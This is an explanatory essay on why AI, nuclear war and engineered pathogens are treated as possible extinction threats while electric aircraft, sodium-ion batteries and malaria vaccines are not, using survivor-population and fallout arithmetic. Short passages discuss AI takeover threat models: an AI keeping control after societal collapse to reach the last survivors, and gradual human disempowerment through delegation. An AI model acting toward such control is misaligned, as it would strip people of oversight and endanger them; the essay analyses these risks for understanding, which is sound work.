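# Why AI, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens are called extinction threats and most new technologies are not

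## What it means to say that a technology could cause human extinction

Human extinction is the death of every human being. Researchers usually separate its possible causes into natural ones, such as a large asteroid impact, and man-made ones. Man-made causes include technologies, and experts most often name nuclear weapons, some kinds of bioengineering and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They generally don't consider electric aircraft, new batteries or vaccines extinction threats.

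On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of the AI companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders of Meta did not sign. Nobody has circulated a comparable statement about batteries or aircraft, although both sometimes kill people.

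The sentence applies the word "extinction" only to AI. It describes pandemics and nuclear war as very large risks, which is weaker and probably right. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) judged that a nuclear war was unlikely to wipe out humanity directly and that a natural pandemic was very unlikely to be the main cause of extinction. Either could still kill enormous numbers of people, so it helps to have a separate word for catastrophes that fall short of extinction.

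### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills or ruins people on a world scale but from which humanity can recover. Researchers disagree about how large such a disaster must be. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposal that sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another, used by the Global Challenges Foundation, that sets it at the deaths of a tenth of the world's population, or about 820 million people today. The 1918 influenza killed somewhere between 17 million and 100 million people, which is above the lower threshold but well below the higher one.

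The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. This includes some futures with survivors, such as a collapse from which no civilisation ever recovers. In December 2022, the US Congress defined the related term "existential risk" more narrowly in the U.S. Code, as the potential for human extinction.

Each of these outcomes needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that a reason to expect severe disruption is not by itself a reason to expect extinction. People live far apart, they depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, and some could adapt after their institutions collapsed. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why those people would not survive.

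Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg point out in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020) that, on many ethical views, extinction would be far worse than the deaths alone because it would also prevent every later generation from existing. Critics cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh reply that counting future generations in this way can draw attention away from catastrophes that people, especially marginalised and indigenous peoples, are living through now. This dispute is about priorities and doesn't affect whether anyone would survive a given disaster.

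### How few people could start again

The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) put the world's population at 8.2 billion. Even a tiny fraction of that is a lot of people:

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a germ that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. Archaeologists and biologists have tried to estimate how many survivors that would take.

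One approach is to ask how small a band of hunter-gatherers can get before ordinary bad luck, such as a run of deaths or a shortage of daughters, wipes it out. The traditional answer was about 500. That figure was based in large part on the average size of Aboriginal Australian language groups, many of which had fewer than 200 members. White (2017), in *A Model-Based Analysis of the Minimum Size of Demographically-Viable Hunter-Gatherer Populations*, tested it with a simulation in which people married, had children and died at rates similar to those of real foragers. Groups of about 150 almost always lasted the full 400 simulated years, and nine of the 67,614 runs with larger populations died out. When the only marriage rule was a basic incest taboo, 40 to 60 people could be enough.

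White programmed death rates in the simulation to fall whenever the population dropped below a set size. This helps small groups survive, but survivors of a world disaster could not count on it. Fertility also matters a great deal. In an earlier model by Moore, which White describes, groups of up to 60 people with low fertility always died out eventually, while groups of ten with high fertility sometimes grew quickly.

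Settling an unfamiliar continent seems to take more people. *Minimum founding populations for the first peopling of Sahul* (Bradshaw, Ulm and colleagues, 2019) examines the ice-age landmass that joined Australia to New Guinea. It calculates that 1,300 to 1,550 founders would have kept the risk of near-extinction to about one in ten, whether they all arrived together or in groups of at least 130 over several centuries.

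Genetic estimates of how many people founded the population of the Americas differ widely. *On the Number of New World Founders* (Hey, 2005) gives fewer than 80, while *A Three-Stage Colonization Model for the Peopling of the Americas* gives 1,000 to 5,400. Both are effective population sizes, which count roughly the people who pass on their genes, so the actual groups were probably larger. Because these are estimates of how many founders there were, rather than how many were needed, a smaller group might also have established a lasting population.

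Conservation biologists tend to set higher minimum populations because they consider longer periods. American Scientist's *A Magic Number?* describes the work of a team that modelled 1,198 species and concluded that 500 individuals can guard against inbreeding, but that long-term evolutionary success takes about 5,000. Other ecologists doubt that a single minimum applies to every species.

Our own ancestors may have come close to extinction. In Scientific American's *Human Ancestors Nearly Went Extinct 900,000 Years Ago*, the geneticist Haipeng Li describes evidence that the breeding population fell to 1,280 and stayed there for about 117,000 years. Cousins and Durvasula (2025) disputed the finding in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, and Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) have since defended it in *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations*, so it is safer not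 to rely on this example.

Even the highest of these estimates is less than a hundredth of 820,000. A disaster would have to kill all but one person in every 55 million to leave fewer than White's 150. It also matters where the survivors are. If a disaster spared one person in 10,000 everywhere, a city of a million would have 100 survivors of all ages, most of them strangers to each other, with no working water supply. If it instead spared a few islands completely, whole societies would carry on with their farms and clinics.

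### What any path to extinction needs

To cause human extinction, something must reach everyone, kill or sterilise those it reaches, last long enough to do the same to those who survive at first, and continue despite attempts to stop it.

Killing everyone directly is hard because the harm has to reach even submarine crews, isolated peoples and people in shelters. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues see only three plausible ways this could happen. The harm could be present everywhere, like a poison spread through the whole atmosphere. People could carry it with them, as they carry an infection that shows no symptoms for weeks. Or someone, human or otherwise, could find and kill the people who are left. The researchers dismiss a fourth possibility, that a disaster would hit every group by chance, as too unlikely to worry about.

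The harm must also kill nearly everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that diseases from Europe killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. That is among the worst things ever to happen to a large human population, but if the same share of people died today, 820 million would still be alive. Sterilising people could also cause extinction, but much more slowly, because those already alive would live out their lives. Doctors would have decades to look for a remedy.

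Duration matters because some people have several years of food stored and others can live off land that the disaster missed. A large asteroid would kill people near the impact, but it is dangerous mainly because the dust it throws up could stop crops from growing worldwide for years. To cause extinction, a harm that fades sooner would have to be followed by further action against the survivors. Vermeer's team, which tried to work out how an AI could kill everyone, concluded that the AI would have to keep acting after society had begun to collapse.

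People will try to save themselves during a disaster, but their efforts can fail because the damage is worldwide from the start, it spreads faster than anyone can react, or nobody recognises the danger until late. The disaster can also weaken the response by destroying communications or trust between governments.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues turn this into a simple formula. Let *c* be the probability that a given danger causes a catastrophe at all, *g* the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* the probability that the global catastrophe then ends in extinction. The probability of extinction is the product:

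*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

If each of the three factors were one in ten, their product would be one in a thousand. If any factor is close to zero, so is the product, however high the other two are. This is why the great majority of harmful events pose almost no risk of extinction. A plane crash, for example, is catastrophic for the people involved but has no way of becoming a global catastrophe.

Extinction could also have more than one cause. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of a world so damaged by nuclear war that it cannot divert an approaching asteroid. A collapse of civilisation might likewise leave a weakened population that a later hazard could wipe out. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat how likely this is as an open question, and ÓhÉigeartaigh considers total extinction "a very high bar" even for several disasters combined.

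### Permanent disempowerment

People who worry about AI also fear a second outcome that does not require mass death. Sienicki and Sienicki call it permanent human disempowerment, in which people may remain numerous and even prosperous but have lost any real influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic way to regain it. This counts as an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense but falls outside the definition in US law.

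Human disempowerment could happen gradually. Governments and firms might hand one decision after another to automated systems because the systems do the job better, and each step could be sensible on its own. Delegation becomes disempowerment only if people permanently lose the ability to take those decisions back. A government that lets software draft its budget has given up nothing permanent as long as it can still reject the draft. Permanent loss is hard to establish even in principle, because failing to recover control by a given date does not show that recovery is impossible. People may also disagree about which kinds of influence matter.

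Disempowerment could still end in extinction. Vermeer's team counted only the death of every human as extinction and stressed how difficult that would be to bring about. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI in lasting control could take as long as it needed to reach the last survivors, and nobody would be able to stop it. This seems right, but it assumes that humans have already lost control, and most of the disagreement is about whether that could happen.

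### Accident, misuse and side effect

A technology can do harm because something goes wrong, because someone intends it, or because ordinary use has a slow effect that people overlook. These differences matter mostly for prevention.

In an accident, a fairly small number of people set off damage they did not intend. For example, a faulty warning system might start a nuclear war, or a dangerous germ might escape from a laboratory. Often the people in charge know about the danger but their precautions fail. With a new technology, they may not know the danger exists and so take no precautions.

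Better safety engineering does little against people who mean to do harm, but few groups have ever wanted to kill everyone. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make an anthrax weapon and carried out nerve-agent attacks, hoped to kill all of humanity except its own several thousand members. By the estimates above, even that would have left enough people to start again. War is a mixed case, since governments intend the killing but hardly ever intend human extinction.

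Slow side effects usually involve very many people who mean no harm. Builders used asbestos widely before anyone realised it made people ill, and the world burned fossil fuels on a large scale for many decades before scientists understood the effect on the climate. When harm builds slowly, people have time to respond once they notice it, but by then they may depend on the product, and each user may have a reason to carry on while everyone shares the harm. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues know of no hidden side effect that has threatened extinction so far.

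### Dangerous, or said to be dangerous

A harmless invention would stay harmless however many professors signed a statement about it, just as asbestos was harmful in the years when nobody warned against it. The 2023 sentence is good evidence of what its signers were willing to say in public. The press release also mentions a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future, which is evidence of public opinion in America.

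Some critics went further and questioned the signers' motives. On the day the statement came out, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the industry leaders who signed it stood to gain, because the rules they were asking for would entrench their own power. They also saw a mismatch between words and conduct, since executives who believed that current systems or their immediate successors could wipe everyone out ought to shut down their data centres at once. They inferred that most signers expected the danger to come later, after some scientific advance that nobody could yet predict.

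These are fair reasons to be careful about relying on the signers' word, but much weaker reasons to think the statement false, since a company can profit from a true warning. Checking whether the signers were right means looking at what AI could do, just as checking whether a battery could cause extinction means looking at what the battery could do.

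## Electric aircraft, sodium-ion batteries and malaria vaccines: why their damage stays limited

Electric aircraft, sodium-ion batteries and malaria vaccines are new enough that engineers and doctors are still learning how they fail. We can estimate the most harm each could do by supposing that every unit in use fails at once, in the worst possible way, and counting the deaths. Real failures would be much milder. But if even the worst case would leave nearly everyone alive, the technology's damage is bounded by the number of devices or doses in use and the number of people near them.

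### Electric aircraft

An electric aircraft drives its propellers with battery-powered motors. Many of the new designs are eVTOLs (electric vertical take-off and landing aircraft), which rise like a helicopter. Several companies hope to run them as air taxis. Nobody bought a ticket for one in 2026, according to AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026), and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not certified any. Electric aircraft flew routes in about a dozen US states under a federal test programme. In July, two aeroplanes built by Beta Technologies relayed a genetically modified pig heart from Virginia to Baltimore. Ryan (2026) reported in *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027* that two of the main eVTOL developers had put off their first passenger flights by another year.

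In Europe, small passenger aircraft of this type have to meet the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *SC-VTOL-02* standards. The first version allowed commercial air taxis at most one catastrophic equipment failure per billion flight hours and required that no single failure be catastrophic. US guidance for small conventional aeroplanes is looser, allowing one per ten million or one per hundred million hours.

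Regulators apply the target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours to each type of failure separately. If 10,000 air taxis each flew 2,000 hours a year, or 20 million hours in total, each type could cause one catastrophic failure every 50 years. If the aircraft could fail catastrophically in a hundred different ways, the fleet could have two such failures a year and still meet the standard. Crashes from bad weather or pilot error would add to that number.

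This arithmetic assumes that failures are independent. In a common-cause failure, a single fault, such as a bad software update, makes many copies of a product fail at once. Designers already look for shared faults within a single aircraft, where several motors might have the same weakness. *Guidance for Common mode analysis for lift* (2025), from the European aviation standards body EUROCAE, covers this problem for eVTOL lift systems. The FAA accepts designs with parts that have no backup, but according to AIN (2024), the agency requires Joby to prevent any single part's failure from having a catastrophic effect. These rules make each aircraft safer, but they don't guarantee that a fleet has no shared faults.

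Suppose all 10,000 aircraft are in the air, each with a pilot and four passengers (the number Joby's aircraft carries), and all crash without survivors. The crashes would kill 50,000 people, or one in every 164,000 people worldwide. If each crash also killed 20 people on the ground, the total would be 250,000. The whole fleet is very unlikely to be in the air at once, because at 2,000 flight hours a year per aircraft, less than a quarter would be flying at any given time on average. For crashes to kill all 8.2 billion people as occupants, more than 1.6 billion full aircraft would have to be flying at once.

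### Sodium-ion batteries

A sodium-ion battery stores energy by moving sodium ions between two electrodes, much as a lithium-ion battery does with lithium. Sodium is over 1,000 times more abundant than lithium, according to a press release from CATL (2026), a Chinese company that is the world's largest maker of electric-vehicle batteries. Sodium cells store less energy for their size, which is a drawback in a car but matters much less in a stationary battery.

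Sodium-ion batteries are now sold commercially, but still on a small scale. Li (2026), in *CATL turns sodium-ion batteries into lithium hedge for EVs and grid storage*, reported plans to put them in 10,000 to 20,000 electric vehicles during 2026. CATL launched a sodium storage system for power grids in June and expected to ship 1 gigawatt-hour (GWh) of it by the end of the year. Qi (2026), in *China's CATL bets big on sodium-ion batteries amid lithium volatility*, reported that the company is also spending $742 million to raise output. Monika (2026), in *CATL, INTILION plan 3-GWh sodium-ion storage rollout in Europe*, described a further plan to install 3 GWh over five years in countries including Germany, Switzerland and Austria.

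Thermal runaway is the accident that battery engineers worry about most. A damaged, overcharged or badly made cell heats up until its materials start to react. The reactions give off more heat, which speeds them up, and the cell may release flammable gas and catch fire. The heat can then start the same reactions in neighboring cells.

Sodium cells generally tolerate heat better than lithium cells. MIT Technology Review listed thermal stability among their advantages, in a passage quoted by Slashdot's *2026's Breakthrough Technologies?* (2026). The start-up Alsym Energy has developed a sodium battery that doesn't burn, according to a Fast Company article excerpted in MIT News' *The 6 next big things in sustainability and energy for 2026*. Most other sodium cells contain a flammable liquid, so a large installation could have a serious fire.

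In a worst case, all 20,000 vehicles would catch fire at once with five people in each, and all 100,000 people would die. The grid batteries would add little to the total because there are so few of them. CATL's units hold about 30 megawatt-hours each, so 1 GWh takes only 34 units. If all of them burned and each killed 100 people nearby, another 3,400 people would die.

Adding up the stored energy makes batteries look more alarming. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is 1,000 GWh, or 3.6 × 10¹⁵ joules. A megaton of TNT releases 4.184 × 10¹⁵ joules. Therefore:

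1 TWh = 3.6 ÷ 4.184 ≈ 0.86 megatons of TNT

CATL's 1 GWh equals 860 tons of TNT. If the world's factories made 5 TWh of batteries of all types in a year, which is a generous assumption, the fully charged batteries would store the energy of 4.3 megatons of TNT. Castle Bravo, the largest nuclear bomb the United States ever tested, released 15 megatons, and matching it would take more than 17 TWh of batteries. These figures leave out the heat from burning plastic and electrolyte, which can exceed the stored electrical energy, so the gap between a year's batteries and the bomb might be smaller.

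But energy is a poor measure of danger. A kilogram of sugar contains about four times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT, but TNT is dangerous because it releases its energy almost instantly. A nuclear bomb does the same with far more energy in one place. CATL's storage system takes one to eight hours to discharge, depending on how the customer sets it up. A battery fire is faster but still has to move from cell to cell, and a year's worth of batteries would be spread across millions of cars and buildings. A virus particle holds almost no energy, yet the 1918 influenza killed at least 17 million people because the virus multiplied in each person it infected.

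### Malaria vaccines

Malaria killed about 597,000 people in 2023, and about three quarters of those who died in Africa were children under five, according to *Status of Malaria Vaccine Introduction*. There are now two malaria vaccines. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommended the first, RTS,S, for wide use in 2021, and R21 followed. Twenty-five countries in sub-Saharan Africa had added malaria vaccines to their routine childhood immunisations by 2026. In July, ABC News' *The new malaria vaccine helps in Africa but faces dosing test* (2026) reported that vaccination was helping to reduce severe illness.

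Both vaccines consist of protein particles plus an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. *R21/Matrix-M™ malaria vaccine* explains that yeast cells make R21 by joining part of a malaria parasite protein to a hepatitis B protein, and that the joined molecules assemble into particles. The particles resemble viruses in size and shape but have no genes, so they cannot infect cells or copy themselves. If a dose injured a child, the injury could not spread to anyone else. A self-spreading vaccine, which some researchers have proposed for wild animals, would not have this limit.

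In the phase 3 trial of the malaria vaccine R21, 4,878 children in four African countries received either R21 or a rabies vaccine. *Safety and efficacy of malaria vaccine candidate R21/Matrix-M in African children* (2024) reports that over 12 months, R21 was 75% effective against a first episode of malaria where the disease is seasonal and 68% where it spreads all year. Fever after the injection was common. Serious adverse events did not differ significantly between the groups, and the researchers attributed no deaths to the vaccine. Whether R21 prevents severe malaria is less certain. *Efficacy and safety of RTS, S and R21 malaria vaccines in children* estimates that it reduces severe malaria by two-thirds, but the margin of error just includes no effect.

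A trial of this size can miss rare harms. As a rule of thumb, if none of *n* people suffer a particular harm, researchers can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/*n*. The main analysis included 3,103 children who received R21, and none died from the vaccine, so the risk of death is probably below about one in 1,000. A risk just under that limit would still mean nearly 1,000 deaths for every million children vaccinated.

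*Safety profile of the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine in infants and children* (Guerra Mendoza, Garric and colleagues, 2019) examines in detail three worrying results from the earlier RTS,S trial. Among children who joined at 5 to 17 months old, 21 of the 5,948 who received RTS,S had meningitis, compared with one of the 2,974 in the control group. Cerebral malaria, in which the patient loses consciousness, was about twice as common with the vaccine. During the trial, 2.4% of vaccinated girls died, compared with 1.3% of girls in the control group. Doctors running the trial did not attribute any death to the vaccine.

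Guerra Mendoza and colleagues, who included staff of the vaccine's manufacturer, GSK, thought the meningitis and cerebral malaria results were probably due to chance. The trial found no excess of either illness among children who joined as younger infants. Klein, Shann and colleagues had already raised the girls' deaths in a 2016 editorial, *RTS,S Malaria Vaccine and Increased Mortality in Girls*, and pointed out that the vaccine had not reduced deaths overall.

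The WHO wanted these results checked before it recommended wide use. Ghana, Kenya and Malawi began a pilot programme in 2019, introducing RTS,S in a randomly chosen half of 158 areas and delaying it in the rest. *Assessing safety in the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine implementation programme* (Schellenberg, Hamel and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff at 18 hospitals looked for meningitis and cerebral malaria, village reporters recorded children's deaths, and an independent board reviewed the data every six months.

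The comparison areas mattered because young children there often fall seriously ill with or without a vaccine. Doctors tend to report an illness as a possible side effect only if it comes soon after an injection. Schellenberg and colleagues warn that comparing such reports between areas could have made the vaccine look dangerous when it wasn't and might have led health services to withdraw it.

By April 2021, 652,673 children had received at least one dose. Asante, Mathanga and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility, safety, and impact of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine*, compared the areas and found no evidence of any of the three dangers. In their results, a ratio of 1 means that the vaccine made no difference:

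| Suspected danger | Ratio, vaccine areas to comparison areas | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital admission with meningitis | 0.63 | 0.22 to 1.79 |
| Hospital admission with cerebral malaria | 1.03 | 0.61 to 1.74 |
| Deaths of girls relative to boys | 1.03 | 0.88 to 1.21 |

The first two intervals are wide because both illnesses were rare. So Asante and colleagues calculated what the pilot would have shown if the original dangers were real, allowing for children who missed their vaccinations. The results were not consistent with a real danger of meningitis or extra deaths among girls. They could not rule out the effect on cerebral malaria, which remained somewhat uncertain. Hospital admissions for severe malaria fell by 32%. *Status of Malaria Vaccine Introduction* reports later figures from the same programme, with 22% fewer of these admissions and 13% fewer deaths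 from all causes except injury.

Nearly 1.3 million children had received RTS,S by the end of the pilot. If the difference in girls' deaths had been real and equally large in the pilot, it would have meant roughly 7,000 extra deaths, so it was worth checking. In the worst case, a vaccine that killed every child who received it, the pilot would have been one of the worst medical disasters in history and would have killed about one in every 6,400 people worldwide.

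### What keeps the damage limited

The three calculations have the same form. Let *N* be the number of units in use, *f* the fraction that fail and *k* the average number of people that each failure kills. The number of deaths is then:

*D* = *N* × *f* × *k*

A common-cause failure can raise *f* to at most 1, the value the worst cases assume, but it cannot increase the number of aircraft or doses.

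| Worst case | Deaths | Share of humanity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 air taxis crash with five aboard | 50,000 | 1 in 164,000 |
| 20,000 sodium-powered vehicles burn with five aboard | 100,000 | 1 in 82,000 |
| RTS,S kills every child in the pilot who received it | 1.3 million | 1 in 6,400 |

Even if all three happened on the same day, they would cause far fewer than 10 million deaths, the lowest proposed threshold for a global catastrophe.

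These numbers are small partly because the products are new, and a successful product can end up almost everywhere. Most adults already keep a lithium battery within reach, in their phone. If every phone caught fire tonight, many people would be burned and many houses would catch fire, but most people would survive, because *k* for a phone is far below one. To cause extinction, a product would have to be close to nearly everyone, kill nearly everyone close to it, and fail everywhere before people could get rid of it. None of these three technologies comes close to meeting those conditions.

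Small failures also tend to reveal a fault before it can affect every unit. Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The same flight-control software contributed to both crashes. Regulators around the world grounded the model within days of the second crash. Arguably they should have done so after the first, but they still acted when the fault had destroyed only two of the hundreds of aircraft that shared it.

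The RTS,S pilot deliberately applied the same principle. Its organisers agreed beforehand that the WHO could recommend wider use if the suspected dangers did not reappear and the vaccine seemed to be working. If the dangers had been real, the pilot would have exposed hundreds of thousands of children to them, rather than the many millions who might receive the vaccine later.

Early warning of this sort works only if the harm appears soon and people can trace it to its cause. A four-year pilot would have missed a vaccine injury that took 20 years to develop, although the injury would still have affected only people who received the vaccine. CFCs damaged the ozone layer, but the refrigerators that used them worked well, so breakdowns could not have alerted anyone to the harm.

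A warning is also useful only if somebody can act on it. Regulators can ground a fleet, and a health ministry can stop giving a vaccine. CATL designed its storage system so that operators can isolate and replace a faulty module without shutting down the rest. Stopping quickly keeps *N* from growing because a parked aircraft or an unopened vial causes no further harm.

### Indirect harms

The formula counts only people the product kills directly, but new products can also change how people behave. For instance, parents might take fewer precautions against mosquitoes once their children have had a malaria vaccine. Asante and colleagues looked for this and found no evidence that vaccination reduced the use of insecticide-treated bed nets or the uptake of other vaccines.

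Mining for battery materials can injure workers and pollute rivers far from the people who use the batteries. The damage grows with the quantity of material and mostly affects people who live or work near the mines and refineries. Sodium-ion batteries probably reduce it somewhat by replacing lithium, although they need other materials too.

The formula fits military use less well because an armed aircraft can attack more than once. An electric aircraft could also carry a nuclear bomb or a dangerous germ, but the bomb or germ would cause most of the deaths, and a truck might deliver it just as well. AIN reported that three manufacturers tested autonomous flight in the US programme in 2026, all for peaceful purposes. However, a very large fleet of armed autonomous aircraft that picked its own targets could keep searching for survivors, which is one of the few ways to kill people who live far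 apart. That danger would come from the software and the weapons, and it would be much the same if the aircraft burned kerosene.

Dependence on the power grid is the most serious challenge to the idea that damage stays near the product. A blackout can kill people hundreds of kilometres from the nearest battery by stopping water pumps and hospital equipment, so *k* could become very large. If most of a country's storage came from one manufacturer and ran the same control software, one bad update might disable it all. Grids are still far from relying on sodium batteries that heavily. All the sodium batteries CATL planned to ship in 2026 could replace one large power station for about an hour.

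If countries come to rely on sodium-ion batteries, they can reduce the risk by buying from several manufacturers and keeping other sources of power. There is also no worldwide grid that one failure could bring down. A permanent blackout everywhere would probably kill an enormous number of people, mostly by cutting off food and clean water. But hundreds of millions of people live without electricity today, and many of them grow their own food.

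## Nuclear weapons and industrial gases: damage carried by the atmosphere

Everyone depends on the same atmosphere, so damage to it can spread worldwide, whereas a blackout stops where the grid ends. When the Indonesian volcano Tambora erupted in 1815, its sulphur formed a thin haze high in the air that dimmed the sun around the world. The next year crops failed in New England, on the other side of the planet, and farmers sold livestock they couldn't feed.

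Whether a substance can do harm at that distance depends mostly on how long it stays in the air. Winds take about a month to carry a gas or fine dust around a hemisphere, and about a year to mix it into the other one. Rain removes most smoke within days or weeks, before it can get that far. If people release *E* tonnes of something every year, and it lasts an average of *τ* years, the amount in the air eventually levels off at:

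*M* = *E* × *τ*

Emitting one tonne a year of a substance that lasts a week in the air keeps about 20 kilograms there at any time. If the substance lasts a century, the amount builds up to 100 tonnes.

### How far blast and fallout reach

Nine countries had roughly 12,187 nuclear warheads at the beginning of 2026, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a running count by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025).

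| Country | Warheads, including retired ones |
| --- | --- |
| Russia | 5,420 |
| United States | 5,042 |
| China | 620 |
| France | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 |
| India | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 |
| Israel | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 |

About 9,745 of these are in military stockpiles, and the rest are waiting to be dismantled. Kristensen and colleagues count 3,912 on long-range missiles or at bomber bases. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, counts 4,012 as deployed. The difference matches the roughly 100 shorter-range American bombs in Europe. The world total is far below its 1986 peak of about 70,300, but the number of usable warheads is rising again.

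A one-megaton bomb exploding in the air flattens most houses within about 7 kilometres, an area of roughly 150 square kilometres. Most of today's 12,187 warheads are much smaller, but even if all of them were that powerful and no two hit the same place, they would flatten just over 1% of the world's land. Far more than 1% of people could die, because people are concentrated in cities. In one widely used scenario, 4,400 warheads explode over cities in seven countries, including the United States, Russia and China, and directly kill 360 million people, about one in 20 worldwide.

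Fallout spreads further, because a bomb that explodes at ground level sucks up soil, which becomes radioactive and drops back to earth downwind. In 1976 the physicist Bernard Feld estimated that a ground explosion with one megaton of fission energy would spread lethal fallout over about 2,500 square kilometres. By that estimate, 12,187 such bombs could cover a fifth of the world's land with lethal fallout. Covering all of it would take about 60,000 bombs, according to *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study that the US government commissioned.

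Even then, people in good shelters could survive, because radiation from fallout drops quickly at first. It falls roughly tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion, so after two days the level is about a hundredth of what it was after one hour.

The finest radioactive particles stay up longer and do spread around the world, but they spread very thinly. Willis and colleagues cite an assessment from the early 1960s that fallout from 92 megatons of fission gave people an average dose of 0.098 rem, a unit of radiation dose. If today's 12,187 warheads each released a full megaton from fission, the average dose would be:

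0.098 × 12,187 ÷ 92 ≈ 13 rem

That would cause many cancers, but a lethal dose is around 500 rem.

A bomb that explodes high above the atmosphere can also damage electronics and power grids across a continent, but it poses little direct danger to living things. To kill people in countries far from any explosion, a nuclear war would have to change the climate.

### From burning cities to failed harvests

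Nuclear winter is global cooling and crop failure caused by soot from cities burning after a nuclear war. Scientists first warned of it in the 1980s.

The flash from a nuclear explosion sets fire to paper, fabric and dry plants several kilometres away. The blast wave that follows can blow out flames, but it also starts new fires by wrecking buildings. If there is enough to burn, the separate fires can merge into a firestorm, in which hot air rises so strongly that it pulls in wind from every side. This happened in Hiroshima in 1945, but not in Nagasaki, which is hillier.

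Most smoke stays in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, where rain washes it out. The stratosphere begins above that, at roughly 10 to 15 kilometres. It has almost no rain, and its air mixes very little vertically because it gets warmer with height, so soot that gets there can stay for years. The soot can also climb higher, because black particles absorb sunlight and heat the air around them, which rises and carries them up.

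We know this can happen because smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose high into the stratosphere and stayed there for many months. But those fires lofted at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, and the smallest nuclear war in most recent studies would have to loft 5 million tonnes.

In 2022, an international team of climate, crop and fishery scientists estimated how many people would starve after a nuclear war. They put six different amounts of soot into a climate model, then fed the resulting weather into models of crops and fish. In the climate model, 5 million tonnes of soot cooled the world's farmland by up to 1.5°C, and 150 million tonnes cooled it by almost 15°C. For comparison, the world as a whole was about 5°C colder than today in the last ice age.

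Crops ripen late or not at all in the cold, and the monsoons bring less rain. In the mildest case, the world's main crops produced 7% fewer calories over the first five years, a bigger drop than any since United Nations records began in 1961. In the worst case, the loss reached about 90% in the third and fourth years. Fishing can't make up for this, since wild sea fish provide only about 0.5% of the calories people eat.

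| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Warheads used | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
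| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan, and the last describes a war between the United States, its allies and Russia that also involves China. The 47-million-tonne war would take 500 warheads, but India and Pakistan together have about 360 today.

The famine figures assume that countries stop trading food and have eaten their reserves by the end of the first year. They also assume that each country then feeds as many of its people as it can and gives the rest nothing. The same models suggest that if people shared food evenly across the world, wasted none of it and ate all the grain they now feed to animals, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. Much of the famine in the smaller wars would therefore come from how people responded. With 150 million tonnes of soot, there would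 be too little food however people shared it.

The estimates leave out adaptations such as switching to hardier crops. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* describes research by ALLFED, a non-profit that studies how to feed people after disasters, on moving crops to warmer regions, farming seaweed and growing protein from microbes in tanks. But the models also leave out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and damage to crops from ultraviolet light. It isn't obvious which omissions matter more.

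### How much soot would rise

All of these numbers start from an assumed amount of soot in the stratosphere. We can think of that amount, *S*, as a product of five factors:

*S* = *A* × *F* × *b* × *s* × *h*

Here *A* is the area that burns, *F* the fuel in each square kilometre, *b* the share of the fuel that burns, *s* the soot from each tonne burned and *h* the share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere. If each factor could be half or double the best guess, the estimate of *S* could be anywhere from 32 times too low to 32 times too high. The errors would rarely all be in the same direction, but the total is still very uncertain even when the uncertainty in each factor is modest.

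Most of the dispute is about how much fuel would burn and how high the soot would rise. In 2018 Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory studied the war in the first row of the table. Earlier studies had assumed that the soot would get high enough to last. Reisner's team simulated the explosion, the fire and the smoke plume, and found that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to remove it and that the climate would hardly change.

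Robock, Toon and Bardeen, who had worked on many of the earlier studies, objected. Reisner's team had modelled a fire in a suburb of Atlanta, which has much less to burn than the centre of a large Indian or Pakistani city, and the simulated fire never became a firestorm. Reisner's team ran more simulations and stood by its conclusion.

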